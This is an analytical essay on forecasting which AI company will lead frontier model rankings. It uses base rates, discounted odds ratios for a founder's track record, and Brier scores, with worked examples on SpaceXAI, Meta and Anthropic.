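Suppose that 80% of famous leaders obtain large amounts of computing power, compared with 20% of other leaders. Suppose also that 30% of organisations with large computing power reach the frontier and 2% of those without it do, whoever is in charge. All four numbers are invented. The chances are then:

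famous leader: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 2% = 24.4%

other leader: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 2% = 7.6%

An organisation with a famous leader is about three times as likely to reach the frontier. If we know nothing else about the organisation, 24.4% is the right forecast, even though fame helps here only by bringing in computing power.

To see what happens when we know more, take 10,000 such organisations, one in ten of them with a famous leader.

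| | Large computing power | No large computing power | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous leader | 240 of 800 (30%) | 4 of 200 (2%) | 244 of 1,000 (24.4%) |
| Other leader | 540 of 1,800 (30%) | 144 of 7,200 (2%) | 684 of 9,000 (7.6%) |
| All | 780 of 2,600 (30%) | 148 of 7,400 (2%) | 928 of 10,000 (9.3%) |

Within each of the first two columns, the leader makes no difference. An organisation with large computing power has a 30% chance with or without a famous leader. Statisticians say computing power "screens off" the record.

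Someone who misses this might treat a famous leader and large computing power as separate evidence. A famous leader is 3.2 times as common among organisations that reached the frontier as among those that did not, and large computing power is 4.2 times as common. Multiplying the starting odds of 928 to 9,072 by both ratios gives odds of about 1.35, or a 57% chance, when the true figure is 30%. Each ratio is correct by itself, but multiplying them is valid only if leaders obtain computing power equally often whatever their records.

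People rarely do this multiplication explicitly. They read that a company has a brilliant leader, then that it has raised billions, hired stars and ordered a vast number of chips, and they become more confident with each fact, even though most of the later facts partly follow from the first.

### How much of the advantage remains

The example unrealistically assumes that everyone uses computing power equally well. A good leader may choose better experiments or keep a strong team together, so their record should still count for something in the forecast after we know their resources.

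The Danish firms that Shaw and Sørensen studied give a rough idea of how much of a founder's advantage remains after allowing for money and staff. Repeat founders led by 98% in sales and by 49% in productivity, which allows for both. On a logarithmic scale, about 60% of the advantage remained (ln 1.49 / ln 1.98 ≈ 0.58), and the working paper's figures give a similar share. Most of these firms are tiny, and their owners had not necessarily succeeded before. Among the venture capital firms, very little of the advantage remained.

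The remaining effect could even be negative, because unknown founders usually have to show investors something impressive, while famous ones may not. In another invented example, 25% of all new laboratories have a strong early research result. Investors fund 80% of famous leaders whatever their results. They fund 65% of unknown leaders who have a strong early result and 5% of those who don't, or 20% overall. So 81% of the funded laboratories with unknown leaders have a strong early result, compared with 25% of those with famous leaders. If funded laboratories reach the frontier 50% of the time with a strong early result and 20% of the time without one, 44% of those with unknown leaders will reach it, but only 27.5% of those with famous leaders.

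Real investors do check famous founders, as Nvidia says it did, so the true difference must be smaller. Still, $2 billion raised by an unknown founder is better evidence about the research than $2 billion raised by Murati or Sutskever.

The more forecasters know about an organisation's money, staff, computing power and models, the less they should add for its leader's record. One way to do this is to raise the leader's odds ratio to a smaller power as they learn more, as in the discount for distance.

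| What the forecaster knows besides the leader's record | Power | Musk's 1.5 to 1.9 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1.5 to 1.9 |
| Money and staff | 0.6 | 1.3 to 1.5 |
| Money, staff and computing power | 0.4 | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| All of these and the scores of its latest models | 0.2 | about 1.1 |

The 0.6 comes from the Danish firms, and the two lower powers are judgements. The largest cut is for model scores because they reflect both the resources and how well the leader used them. If the other evidence puts an organisation's chance at 15%, Musk's record would raise it to 21–25% when forecasters know nothing else about the organisation, but only to 16% or 17% when they know all of these facts.

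Some starting points for a forecast already include part of the leader's record. All twenty start-ups behind the 15% base rate had raised, or could plainly spend, at least $100 million, so a forecaster who starts there shouldn't add anything for a leader's ability to raise that much. A valuation counts the record even more directly, because the price of a company with no product or revenue is largely investors' opinion of its people. Prediction market prices also take the leader into account, since traders betting on SpaceXAI know that Musk runs it. A forecaster should adjust such a price for his record only if there is reason to think traders have misjudged it.

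A leader's record should also count for more in longer-range forecasts. For the ranking at the end of this month, the models are already out or nearly finished, and a record adds almost no information beyond their scores. Today's computing capacity is a poor guide to 2030. Safe Superintelligence expects to have ten times its current capacity within a year, and others will grow too. The leader's record then helps to predict who will be able to pay for the next several generations of chips, so a forecast for several years ahead should use a higher power, perhaps 0.6 even when current resources and scores are known.

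## How past forecasts about SpaceXAI, Meta and Anthropic turned out

Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Dario Amodei entered the AI race with very different records. Comparing some of the dated forecasts about their companies with the results gives a rough idea of whether forecasters would have done better by giving the leader's record more or less weight.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

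Brier score = (probability − result)²

Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a 70% chance to something that happens scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09. If it doesn't happen, they score 0.49. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

Exaggerating doesn't pay under this rule. If the true chance is p and the forecaster announces q, the average score over many such events is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

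The forecaster can't control p(1 − p), and the rest is smallest when q equals p. A single score is still weak evidence, because events that a good forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen one time in ten.

To be scored, a forecast needs a probability and an event that somebody can check on a given date. Most public remarks about SpaceXAI, Meta and Anthropic lack at least one of these.

### Early bets on xAI

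Musk launched xAI in July 2023 with eleven co-founders. On Manifold, a prediction site that uses play money, 156 people bet on whether xAI would be a major laboratory by the start of 2025. *Will xAI AI be a Major AI Lab by 2025?* would resolve yes if people commonly saw xAI as in the same tier as OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic.

One factor the author listed was whether xAI's chief executive appeared with the heads of other laboratories at meetings with world leaders. Musk's fame therefore counted toward the outcome being forecast, so anyone who raised their estimate because he was famous was partly right by definition. One trader complained that Musk could easily create buzz and get the invitations while the research stayed poor.

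The price was about 75% in late August 2024, after the Grok 2 model did well on Arena, and 57% near the close. A 57% forecast scores 0.18 if the answer is yes and 0.32 if no, so either way the traders did about as well as someone who always answers 50%. Much of their doubt was about how the author would rule.

The traders' arguments have held up better than the market price. Those betting on yes pointed to xAI's new cluster of 100,000 chips. An opponent replied that a huge cluster "is great for 2025, not 2024". Grok 3, which xAI trained on that cluster, took first place on Arena about seven weeks after the deadline. Another trader wanted to count papers at leading research conferences. xAI would have done badly by that measure, and forecasters using it would have had no sign that Grok 3 was coming.

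One trader asked ChatGPT, which answered 75%. One of its reasons was that a 2024 xAI model rivalled GPT-4.5, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-4.5 until February 2025.

The cluster was the best clue, and Musk's record had helped produce it. Giving Musk extra weight would have helped a forecaster before xAI announced the cluster, but traders who already knew about it would have been counting the same advantage twice if they did the same.

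### Catching up in August and slipping back by November

By early 2026 xAI was losing the people who had built its models. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reports that six of the twelve founders had gone by 11 February, just after Musk merged xAI into SpaceX. They included Jimmy Ba, who led research and safety, and Tony Wu, who led the reasoning team. A month later, only two of Musk's eleven co-founders remained, and they left soon afterwards.

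In March, forecaster Peter Wildeford estimated that xAI and Meta were about seven months behind the leading labs, although others thought xAI's gap was nearer three months. Musk replied that xAI would catch up within the year, then get so far ahead that people would need a space telescope to see who was second, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *xAI to Match Rivals This Year, Then Leap Light-Years Ahead, Says Musk*. The same week, he had said that xAI "was not built right the first time around" and that he was rebuilding it.

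In April, Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) reported that some SpaceX engineers had been slow to adopt Grok for technical work, and that some xAI staff wrote code with Anthropic's Claude instead. The gamble was SpaceX's deal for Cursor, a start-up that makes an AI coding tool. Quartz (2026) reported a price of $60 billion, all in shares.

SpaceXAI trained its next model, Grok 4.5, with Cursor and announced it on 8 July. According to Wheatley (2026), in *SpaceXAI's newest AI model Grok 4.5 dramatically undercuts Anthropic and OpenAI*, Musk called it "Opus-class", after Anthropic's Claude Opus models, and said it was roughly level with Opus 4.7 in internal tests. Anthropic was already selling Opus 4.8 and the newer Claude Fable 5, so SpaceXAI was behind even by Musk's own account.

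Grok 4.6 followed about a month later. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) gave it 61 points on 12 August, level with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best public model. Claude Opus 5 led with 63 and Claude Fable 5 had 62. Grok 4.3 would have scored 38 on the same scale. Anthropic had announced Fable 5 on 9 June, so on this index SpaceXAI was now about two months behind. Wildeford's seven-month gap may have been based on other measures, so the two gaps are only roughly comparable.

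The financial news site 24/7 Wall St. reported on 20 August, in *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark*, that both models had 59 points and shared first place on an index of how well models use tools and carry out long tasks.

In the week Grok 4.6 came out, Musk forecast that Grok 4.7 would arrive in three to four weeks and "exceed all current models", Axios reported. Grok 4.7 came out on 21 September, more than a week late. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) compares it with two rivals on seven tests. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public when Musk made his forecast, on five and lost on two. Against the newer Claude Fable 5.1, it won three and lost four. The biggest loss was on long tasks in a computer terminal, 38% to 57.9%. Grok 4.7 was much better than Grok 4.6 but fell short of Musk's forecast.

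SpaceXAI's position then weakened. When Artificial Analysis moved to version 5 of its index on 27 October, no Grok model was among the six best, so SpaceXAI was at least eight points behind the leader. On 22 November it had no model in Arena's top ten. (In October Musk also said he would rename the business SpaceXSI, for "Super Intelligence", as Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, reports.)

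Musk's March forecast came true in August if catching up means coming within three points of the top on one index at any time, but it will probably turn out wrong if SpaceXAI has to be that close at the end of the year. Judging by his past promises, such a forecast deserves about a one-in-three chance, which a believer might have raised to 90%.

| Meaning of "catch up within the year" | Score for 33% | Score for 90% |
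|---|---|---|
| Close to the top on one index at some time (happened in August) | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| Close to the top on 31 December (if it doesn't happen) | 0.11 | 0.81 |

In March, when most of the co-founders had left, giving more weight to Musk's past successes would have helped a forecaster predict SpaceXAI's recovery by August. Few other leaders could have bought Cursor with $60 billion of shares. The same extra weight would have made a forecast for late November worse, because the company had relapsed by then. This is consistent with Musk being better at getting a company back into contention than at keeping it there, although one recovery and one relapse are thin evidence.

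Another of Musk's forecasts comes due at the end of 2026. He told investors in August that Grok 5 would be out by then, according to *What Is Grok 5?* (Anna, 2026), a post on a software vendor's blog.

### Meta after Llama 4

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, which disappointed users. Zuckerberg responded by investing $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hiring its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run Meta's AI work.

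Forecasters stayed pessimistic about Meta for about a year. Early in 2026 the forecasting company FutureSearch ranked Meta's models last among those of five companies, and in March Wildeford judged Meta to be as far behind as xAI. Neither published a probability, so neither forecast can be given a Brier score.

In April 2026 Meta's new group released its first model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* presents it as the start of a series. An improved version followed in July. In August Meta added cheaper models, including one small enough for a laptop, but an employee told Axios that the company still felt behind the leading labs.

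Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) announced a much stronger pair of models on 12 October. *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models* (Riley, 2026) reported that the larger one, Muse Wonder Full, scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. In Meta's own comparison, Muse Wonder Full led on two tests of long coding projects, but Opus 5.5 won by 70.5% to 59% on rebuilding complete programs from scratch. Meta warned that it might not have tuned the rival models as well as possible.

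Fifteen days later the index moved to version 5, which had no Meta model in its top six, so Meta was at least eight points behind with the same model. On Arena, Muse Wonder was third on 22 November, behind two Google models and ahead of every model from Anthropic and OpenAI. Depending on the measure, people who dismissed Meta's chances early in 2026 were either badly wrong or only somewhat too pessimistic.

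Zuckerberg's earlier record was the same when Llama 4 disappointed as when Muse Wonder came third, so it can't explain the improvement. Giving that record more weight would have improved forecasts made in early 2026 but worsened those made just before Llama 4. His actions after Llama 4 were better clues. He spent billions on staff, and Meta trained Muse Wonder at its gigawatt data centre, Prometheus. Both were possible because Meta makes large profits from advertising and he controls the company.

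### Anthropic, whose founders had never built a company

Anthropic attracted little public forecasting when it started in 2021. Few people outside AI had heard of its founders, and the sites where people now bet on AI companies were new or didn't yet exist. Investors' decisions are the nearest substitute for forecasts. Anthropic raised roughly $700 million in its first two years, which shows that some investors rated its chances highly.

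A rough forecast for 2021 can also be rebuilt from the list of twenty start-ups. Two of the other nineteen have led Arena, which gives 10.5%. Amodei had never sold a company or listed one on a stock market, and the venture data suggest multiplying the odds by 0.94 for that, which lowers the chance to 10%. The forecast scores 0.81, because Anthropic did go on to lead. Someone who thought that a leader without a big company behind him had almost no chance, say 2%, would score 0.96. (The 10.5% uses results that nobody knew in 2021, so it only shows how the weights compare.)

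Giving less weight to business success would clearly have improved these forecasts, and giving more weight to Amodei's research would have helped too. But eleven other start-ups on the list also had leaders with research records, and none of them has led frontier AI.

By late 2024, according to a trader on Manifold, xAI had raised about $12 billion and was worth $50 billion, while Anthropic had raised about $13 billion and was discussing a valuation of $30–40 billion. xAI was the younger company but was valued more highly, probably partly because of Musk's name. Its investors had some justification, since Grok 3 took first place within months, but a valuation depends on expected profits as well as on the quality of the models. By July 2026 Anthropic's models filled the top five places on Arena, and in October one of them led version 5 of the index.

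### A ranking with no line for the leader

FutureSearch published *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*, its forecast of who would lead at the end of that year, just after xAI had raised $20 billion. The forecast ranks five companies from 1 (best) to 5 on each of five factors and averages the ranks. It mentions Musk once, listing his "pull" in xAI's entry under talent. FutureSearch still ranked xAI last on talent because it thought the company's staff were there for the money.

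The last column below is an addition that shows the average with a sixth factor included. That factor is a rough ranking of the leaders by the companies they had built or run before the current race, in the order Musk, Zuckerberg, Altman, Pichai, Amodei.

| Company | Models | Data | Computing power | Talent | Research automation | Average | With leader's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
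| Google | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Meta | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| xAI | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

Google had the best average in FutureSearch's table, but FutureSearch picked Anthropic because it thought talent and research automation (using AI to speed up AI research) mattered more than the other factors. Anthropic comes out ahead only if those two factors get at least 1.75 times the weight of the others. FutureSearch didn't state its weights, so readers can't check whether it chose them to fit the pick.

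FutureSearch put Google and OpenAI roughly level in second place, and the averages place Meta fourth and xAI fifth. Without probabilities, one way to score this order is to compare the companies in pairs and count how often the higher-ranked one did better. Random guessing would get half of the pairs right on average. On the index of 27 October, eight pairs had a clear result, and FutureSearch was right about all eight. On Arena on 22 November, it was right about only five of eight. It had ranked Anthropic above Google, and both Anthropic and OpenAI above Meta, but Arena's voters preferred the lower-ranked company in all three pairs.

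FutureSearch's forecast was about the quality of a company's AI "broadly construed", which is closer to what the index measures than to what Arena measures. The forecast is for 31 December, so both scores are provisional.

Adding the leader's record to FutureSearch's method would have dropped Anthropic from second to third and left xAI in last place. FutureSearch did well on the October index without it, partly because the computing power and talent factors already reflect much of the advantage a strong record brings. The method was weakest on Meta, which it ranked on the models the company had at the start of the year, giving it little credit for being able to replace them.

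### What the market prices got wrong

Polymarket's prices are easier to score because they come with probabilities and rules. On 29 July, Orrery, which copies those prices, listed xAI's chance of being first at the end of the year as 3%, down from about 4% a week earlier. Grok 4.5 had been out for three weeks by then and hadn't impressed the traders. The table scores several prices on the assumption that Google, which was first on Arena on 22 November, will still be first on 31 December.

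| Date of price | Event | Price | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Google first at the end of June 2026 | 65% | 0.42 |
| Mid-June 2026 | Anthropic first on 31 December | 67% | 0.45 |
| Mid-June 2026 | Google first on 31 December | 15% | 0.72 |
| 29 July 2026 | Google first on 31 December | 12% | 0.77 |
| 29 July 2026 | OpenAI first on 31 December | 9% | 0.01 |
| 29 July 2026 | xAI first on 31 December | 3% | 0.001 |

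(The 0.42 assumes that Anthropic, which led in early July, was also ahead on 30 June.)

The prices for xAI did very well, mostly because it is easy to score well on an unlikely event. Raising the forecast from 3% to 5.5%, as the upper end of Musk's discounted record would, changes the score only from 0.001 to 0.003.

The traders' large errors had little to do with any leader's record. In both cases, they gave a company that was strong at the time about a two-thirds chance, and six months later a different company was ahead. Moving each of the mid-June prices for the four former leaders halfway towards an equal share of 25% would cut their total score from 1.18 to 0.90 if Google stays first. If Anthropic regains first place before the contract settles, the same change would raise the total from 0.14 to 0.38.

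### Three cases out of many

These three companies were chosen because they are interesting, which biases the sample. Two of them have led Arena, and Meta has recovered from a famous failure. Inflection, Adept and Baichuan also had well-known leaders but fared much worse. Anyone who studies only xAI will conclude that forecasts should have given more weight to Musk's record, because raising the forecast for an event that happened always improves its score.

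A fairer test uses every start-up on the earlier list whose leader had built a business worth $1 billion or more. Of these four (xAI, DeepSeek, Baichuan and Light Years Beyond), only xAI has led. The table shows the score from giving all four the same chance of ever leading.

| Chance given to each | How a forecaster might get there | Score for xAI | Average for all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | No weight on the record | 0.72 | 0.198 |
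| 19% | Older venture data, discounted for a new industry | 0.66 | 0.191 |
| 22% | Older venture data, no discount | 0.61 | 0.188 |
| 37% | Newer data on founders with an exit | 0.40 | 0.202 |
| 60% | "Never bet against" such people | 0.16 | 0.310 |

The believer's 60% forecast scores by far the best for xAI alone but by far the worst across all four cases, where forecasts from 15% to 37% score about the same. DeepSeek could still lead one day, which would favour the higher forecasts.

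Even a complete list of AI start-ups, which has twenty companies, is too short to show whether 15% or 22% is the better forecast. Suppose the true chance for such companies is 22%. A forecaster who says 15% will then have a Brier score that is worse by 0.0049 (0.07²) on average than that of one who says 22%. On any single company, luck typically moves the gap between their scores by about 0.058 in either direction. It would take about 560 companies for the average gap to be twice its standard error.

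## Putting the steps together in a worked forecast

Twenty AI start-ups are too few to show whether forecasters should start from a base rate. Forecasting tournaments give better evidence, because thousands of people answer hundreds of questions and the organisers score every answer.

### Whether base rates help forecasters

From 2011 to 2015 the US intelligence community ran a forecasting tournament on questions such as whether Russia would test a long-range missile by a given date. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, gave randomly chosen forecasters less than an hour of training, which taught them, among other things, to find comparable cases and count how often the event had happened (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016, *Developing expert political judgment*). In each of the four years, the trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 12% better than those of untrained forecasters.

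The training covered several other habits, so the experiment can't show how much the base rates contributed. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used in each explanation. Their forecasts were scored from 0 to 2, twice the range used for the AI forecasts earlier. The average score was 0.17 when they used comparable cases and 0.36 when they relied on knowing the powerful people involved and what they wanted. Untrained forecasters averaged 0.49. Forecasters chose their own methods, though, and may have looked for comparable cases mainly when the question was easy.

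Forecasters who tick a box are also reporting only what they think they did. *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) used a program trained to spot comparable cases in 69,263 explanations from the same project. People who used comparable cases more often were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.32. No other feature of the explanations had a stronger link with accuracy, but this one accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in accuracy between forecasters. In a separate group of 485 paid online workers, the correlation was 0.18.

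Karvetski and colleagues use the example of whether North Korea would launch a medium-range missile in the summer of 2019. One forecaster wrote that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths to get attention when he feels ignored. Another wrote that the last such launch had been in 2017. Karvetski and colleagues would bet on the second forecaster to do better over many questions, but they accept that a shrewd reading of an unusual leader will sometimes beat a crude comparison. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) similarly concedes that past cases may fail to predict an outcome beyond all precedent. Musk's admirers could say that he is this kind of exception, but they would still need a way to recognise such exceptions in advance.

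Base rates made less difference to AI forecasters. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested four models from 2024 on 100 questions, using 38 different instructions. Telling the models to start from a base rate improved their Brier scores by 0.011, which could easily be chance given how many instructions were tried. Telling them to use Bayesian reasoning made the scores 0.03 worse and moved the average forecast further from 50%, from 13 percentage points away to 20. Newer models may do better, but people can make the same mistake by multiplying several exaggerated ratios until a forecast looks nearly certain, so it is safer to use few ratios and keep them modest.

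### A new laboratory with a famous founder

Suppose the founder of a payments company worth $20 billion starts an AI laboratory in January 2027. The laboratory has $500 million and no model. The question is whether one of its models will take first place on Arena's overall text ranking before the end of 2031.

Among the start-ups counted earlier, sixteen had a leader who had not built a billion-dollar business, and two of those sixteen (12.5%) have led. We can reasonably round this down to 10%, because newcomers now face richer rivals and no new company has taken first place since February 2025. This figure describes laboratories whose leader lacks an earlier success, so we can convert it to odds and multiply by an odds ratio. The older venture data give a ratio of 1.65 for a founder with an earlier success, and the newer data give 3.2.

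Payments are far from AI, so the record should count for less. Taking the square root of the ratio halves its weight on a logarithmic scale, which is the largest of the discounts for distance suggested earlier.

| Step | Older data | Newer data |
|---|---|---|
| Base-rate odds (10%) | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Odds ratio | 1.65 | 3.2 |
| New odds at full weight | 0.183 | 0.356 |
| Chance at full weight | 15% | 26% |
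| Square root of the ratio | 1.28 | 1.79 |
| New odds at half weight | 0.143 | 0.199 |
| Chance at half weight | 12% | 17% |

A ratio of 2.3 is midway between the two on a logarithmic scale. Its square root is 1.52, which gives a forecast of about 14%. The founder's fame adds four percentage points to the forecast, but the laboratory will still probably never lead.

A forecast as confident as 60% would require a base rate of about 50% if the discounted ratio stayed the same. With a base rate of 10%, the discounted ratio would have to be 13.5, or about 180 before the discount. No study of founders has found a ratio close to 180.

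### Which number matters most

The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their middle values: a base rate of 10%, an odds ratio of 2.3 and half weight.

| Input | Low value | High value | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 5% | 20% | 7% to 27% |
| Odds ratio | 1.65 | 3.2 | 12% to 17% |
| Share of the record that carries over | None | All | 10% to 20% |

The base rate matters most and is the least certain of the three. The confidence interval for all twenty start-ups ran from 3% to 38%, which would put the forecast anywhere from 4% to 48%. The forecast also depends heavily on how the event is defined. If the laboratory had to be first on one particular day, the starting point would be about 1 in 30 and the forecast about 5%.

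Most of the research on founders disputes the size of the odds ratio, but the choice of ratio changes the forecast by only about four points. This is partly because the discount shrinks both the ratios and the gap between them. The newer ratio is 1.9 times the older one before the discount and 1.4 times after it.

A leader's record changes a forecast most when the other evidence is evenly balanced. The same discounted ratio that lifts 10% to 14% would lift 50% to 60%. But a laboratory with an even chance of leading has usually released good models already, and those models change how much the record should count.

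### What three releases do to the record

Suppose the payments founder's laboratory has a twin with an unknown founder, and both release identical models. The more models they release, the closer the two forecasts should get. The shrinkage formula from earlier gives the weight left on the founder's record after n releases:

weight = k / (k + n)

Here k is the luck in a single release relative to the real differences between laboratories. Setting k at 0.75 makes the weight 0.2 after three releases, the same power suggested earlier for a laboratory whose model scores are known. The weight is 0.43 after one release and 0.27 after two, so the ratio of 1.52 falls to 1.20 after one release, 1.12 after two and 1.09 after three.

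The releases also change the odds. Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a model well behind the leaders multiplies the odds by 0.6, and releasing one within a few points of the top doubles them.

| Releases so far | Weak models, famous founder | Weak models, unknown founder | Strong models, famous founder | Strong models, unknown founder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 10.0% | 14.4% | 10.0% |
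| One | 7.4% | 6.3% | 21.0% | 18.2% |
| Two | 4.3% | 3.8% | 33.2% | 30.8% |
| Three | 2.5% | 2.3% | 49.1% | 47.1% |

The famous founder's advantage starts at 4.4 points. It falls to 0.2 points after three weak models and to 2 points after three strong ones. A forecaster who kept the record at full weight would say 57% after three strong models instead of 49%. Counting the record twice therefore causes the largest error after strong models.

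Three releases in quick succession are often versions of one underlying model, so they may count as only one or two pieces of evidence. A single weak model also shouldn't count for much more than it does here, because Anthropic, Google and xAI all released models that trailed OpenAI's before taking first place.

### An established laboratory that has fallen behind

SpaceXAI has released many models, and outsiders have scored them. The forecast is the probability that it will own the highest-scoring public model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index on 30 June 2027, under whichever version is then in use.

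The scores that Artificial Analysis published in August, and the ones that Artificial Analysis published for its new index in October, give three readings of the gap:

| Date in 2026 | Best Grok model | Best rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 July | Grok 4.5: 56 | Claude Fable 5: 62 | 6 |
| 12 August | Grok 4.6: 61 | Claude Opus 5: 63 | 2 |
| 27 October | No more than 50 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 | 8 or more |

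Grok 4.5 had scored 18 points higher than Grok 4.3. In five weeks between July and August, SpaceXAI closed four points of the gap, and at that rate Grok would have taken the lead around the end of August. But rivals release models too, so what matters is how much Grok improves relative to them. The new version of the index may also exaggerate how far Grok fell back, since it also widened the leaders' measured lead over open-weight models.

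The three gaps average 5.3 points, with a standard deviation of 3.1. If gaps followed a bell curve with those values, Grok would be level or ahead about 4% of the time. But three readings give little information about how much a gap can vary. Under Student's t-distribution, which has thicker tails to allow for very small samples, the chance is about 13%. A figure of 8% lies between these two estimates.

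SpaceXAI's plans offer a rough check. In November 2025 Musk said that Grok 5, its next big model, would be the smartest AI by every measure, and he expected it in the first quarter of 2026. According to 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, it had not come out by 7 December. SpaceXAI was still testing Grok 4.8, which Musk admitted on 10 November was not as good as Claude Opus 5.5. He thought Grok 5 should beat Opus 5.5, perhaps in two or three months. People were already sharing what seemed to be test results from Opus 5.6.

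Grok 5 would have to come out by 30 June, take first place and still be there on the day. Musk meets about a third of his deadlines, but June leaves several months to spare, so 75% seems fair for a release by then. If the chance that it takes first place is 30%, and the chance that it keeps it until 30 June is 35%, then

0.75 × 0.30 × 0.35 = 0.079

or about 8% again. All three inputs are judgements, so the agreement is only mildly reassuring.

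SpaceXAI's computing power is a reason not to set the forecast lower. In April Musk said that its Colossus II data centre was training seven models at once. Two of them had 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters, and the smaller matches the size he had given for Grok 5. SpaceXAI has also rewritten its training software from scratch, with help from engineers who had worked on SpaceX's satellites and rockets. But 新智元 notes that Colossus II also supplies Anthropic, under an agreement covering about 325,000 Nvidia chips. Musk's talent for building data centres can therefore also help one of his strongest rivals.

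An 8% chance is odds of 0.087. For a laboratory whose models, money and computers are all known, Musk's record multiplies the odds by about 1.1, raising the chance to 8.7%, or about 9%. Using the full multiplier of 1.5 to 1.9 would give 12% to 14%, but most of the increase would come from counting the data centres and models twice. In a longer-range forecast, where his record counts for more, it would raise a 15% chance for the end of 2030 to between 18% and 21%.

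### Making the contenders add up

Only one company can be first on 30 June, so the chances for all the contenders must add up to 100%. The estimates below for SpaceXAI's rivals are rough judgements based on the October index.

| Company | Estimated one at a time | Divided by 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 33% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 29% |
| Google | 20% | 17% |
| Meta | 10% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI | 9% | 7.5% |
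| Everyone else | 6% | 5% |
| Total | 120% | 100% |

Each estimate in the middle column looks reasonable alone, but together they add up to 120%. Dividing each by 1.2 brings the total to 100% and keeps the companies in proportion. This lowers SpaceXAI's estimate to 7.5%, a bigger change than the adjustment for Musk's record.

Giving SpaceXAI 60% leaves 40% for its rivals. Split in the same proportions, that gives Anthropic about 14% and OpenAI about 13%, although their models were well ahead in October. Other contenders have records too. If Musk's record gives SpaceXAI a ratio of 1.1, Zuckerberg's should give Meta about the same ratio, so neither company gains on the other.

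The "everyone else" row needs more than a token probability. 商傳媒 reported in August that the fifth-best model on LiveBench's coding table came from Abacus.AI, a company that had adapted Moonshot's Kimi K3. The betting site Kalshi had no contract for Abacus.AI, so people could not bet on it there.

Prediction markets show how much one release can change a forecast. In October, 吳 reported that Polymarket traders gave Google a 70% chance of having the best model at the end of the month and Anthropic 23%. Meta's chance had risen from about 1.5% to 3.5% after it released Muse Wonder. That rise multiplied Meta's odds by about 2.4, which is more than Musk's whole record does after the discount for changing industry.

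### Common mistakes and how to spot them

| Mistake | Sign |
|---|---|
| Starting from the biography | The forecaster can't say what chance the same laboratory would have under an unknown leader |
| Leaving the event vague | One day in first place and a whole year in third would both count as a correct forecast |
| Never reducing the weight of the record | The forecast doesn't move when the models disappoint |
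| Treating every release as a turning point | The forecast jumps by 20 points and is back where it started a month later |
| Counting money twice | The forecast rises with every funding round, although investors give the founder as their reason |
| Multiplying the wrong base rate by an odds ratio | Forecasts for the whole reference class average more than its base rate |
| Giving credit to only one leader | Musk's record helps SpaceXAI, but Zuckerberg's does nothing for Meta |
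| Ignoring the rivals | The forecaster has no numbers for them, or the numbers come to more than 100% |
| Adopting the leader's deadline | The date slips and the probability stays the same |

Forecasters could easily make the last mistake with Grok 5. Someone who gave it a 60% chance of taking first place by spring 2026, and now gives it a 60% chance by spring 2027, has moved the date instead of changing the probability.

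In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) analysed more than 400,000 predictions from the Good Judgment Project. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small revisions, while the weakest tended to re-enter their first estimate or make rare, large changes. The small revisions were partly a result of skill, since people who made them also had better first forecasts and so had less to correct. Someone who starts with a poor forecast therefore won't fix it just by revising in small steps.

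A forecast with a deadline should also fall when nothing happens. Suppose the payments founder's laboratory has the same chance of taking the lead in each of the forecast's five years. If two years pass and it hasn't taken the lead, and there is no other news, the 14% should have fallen to about 9%. In practice the fall would be slower at first, because a new laboratory needs a year or two to train anything competitive.
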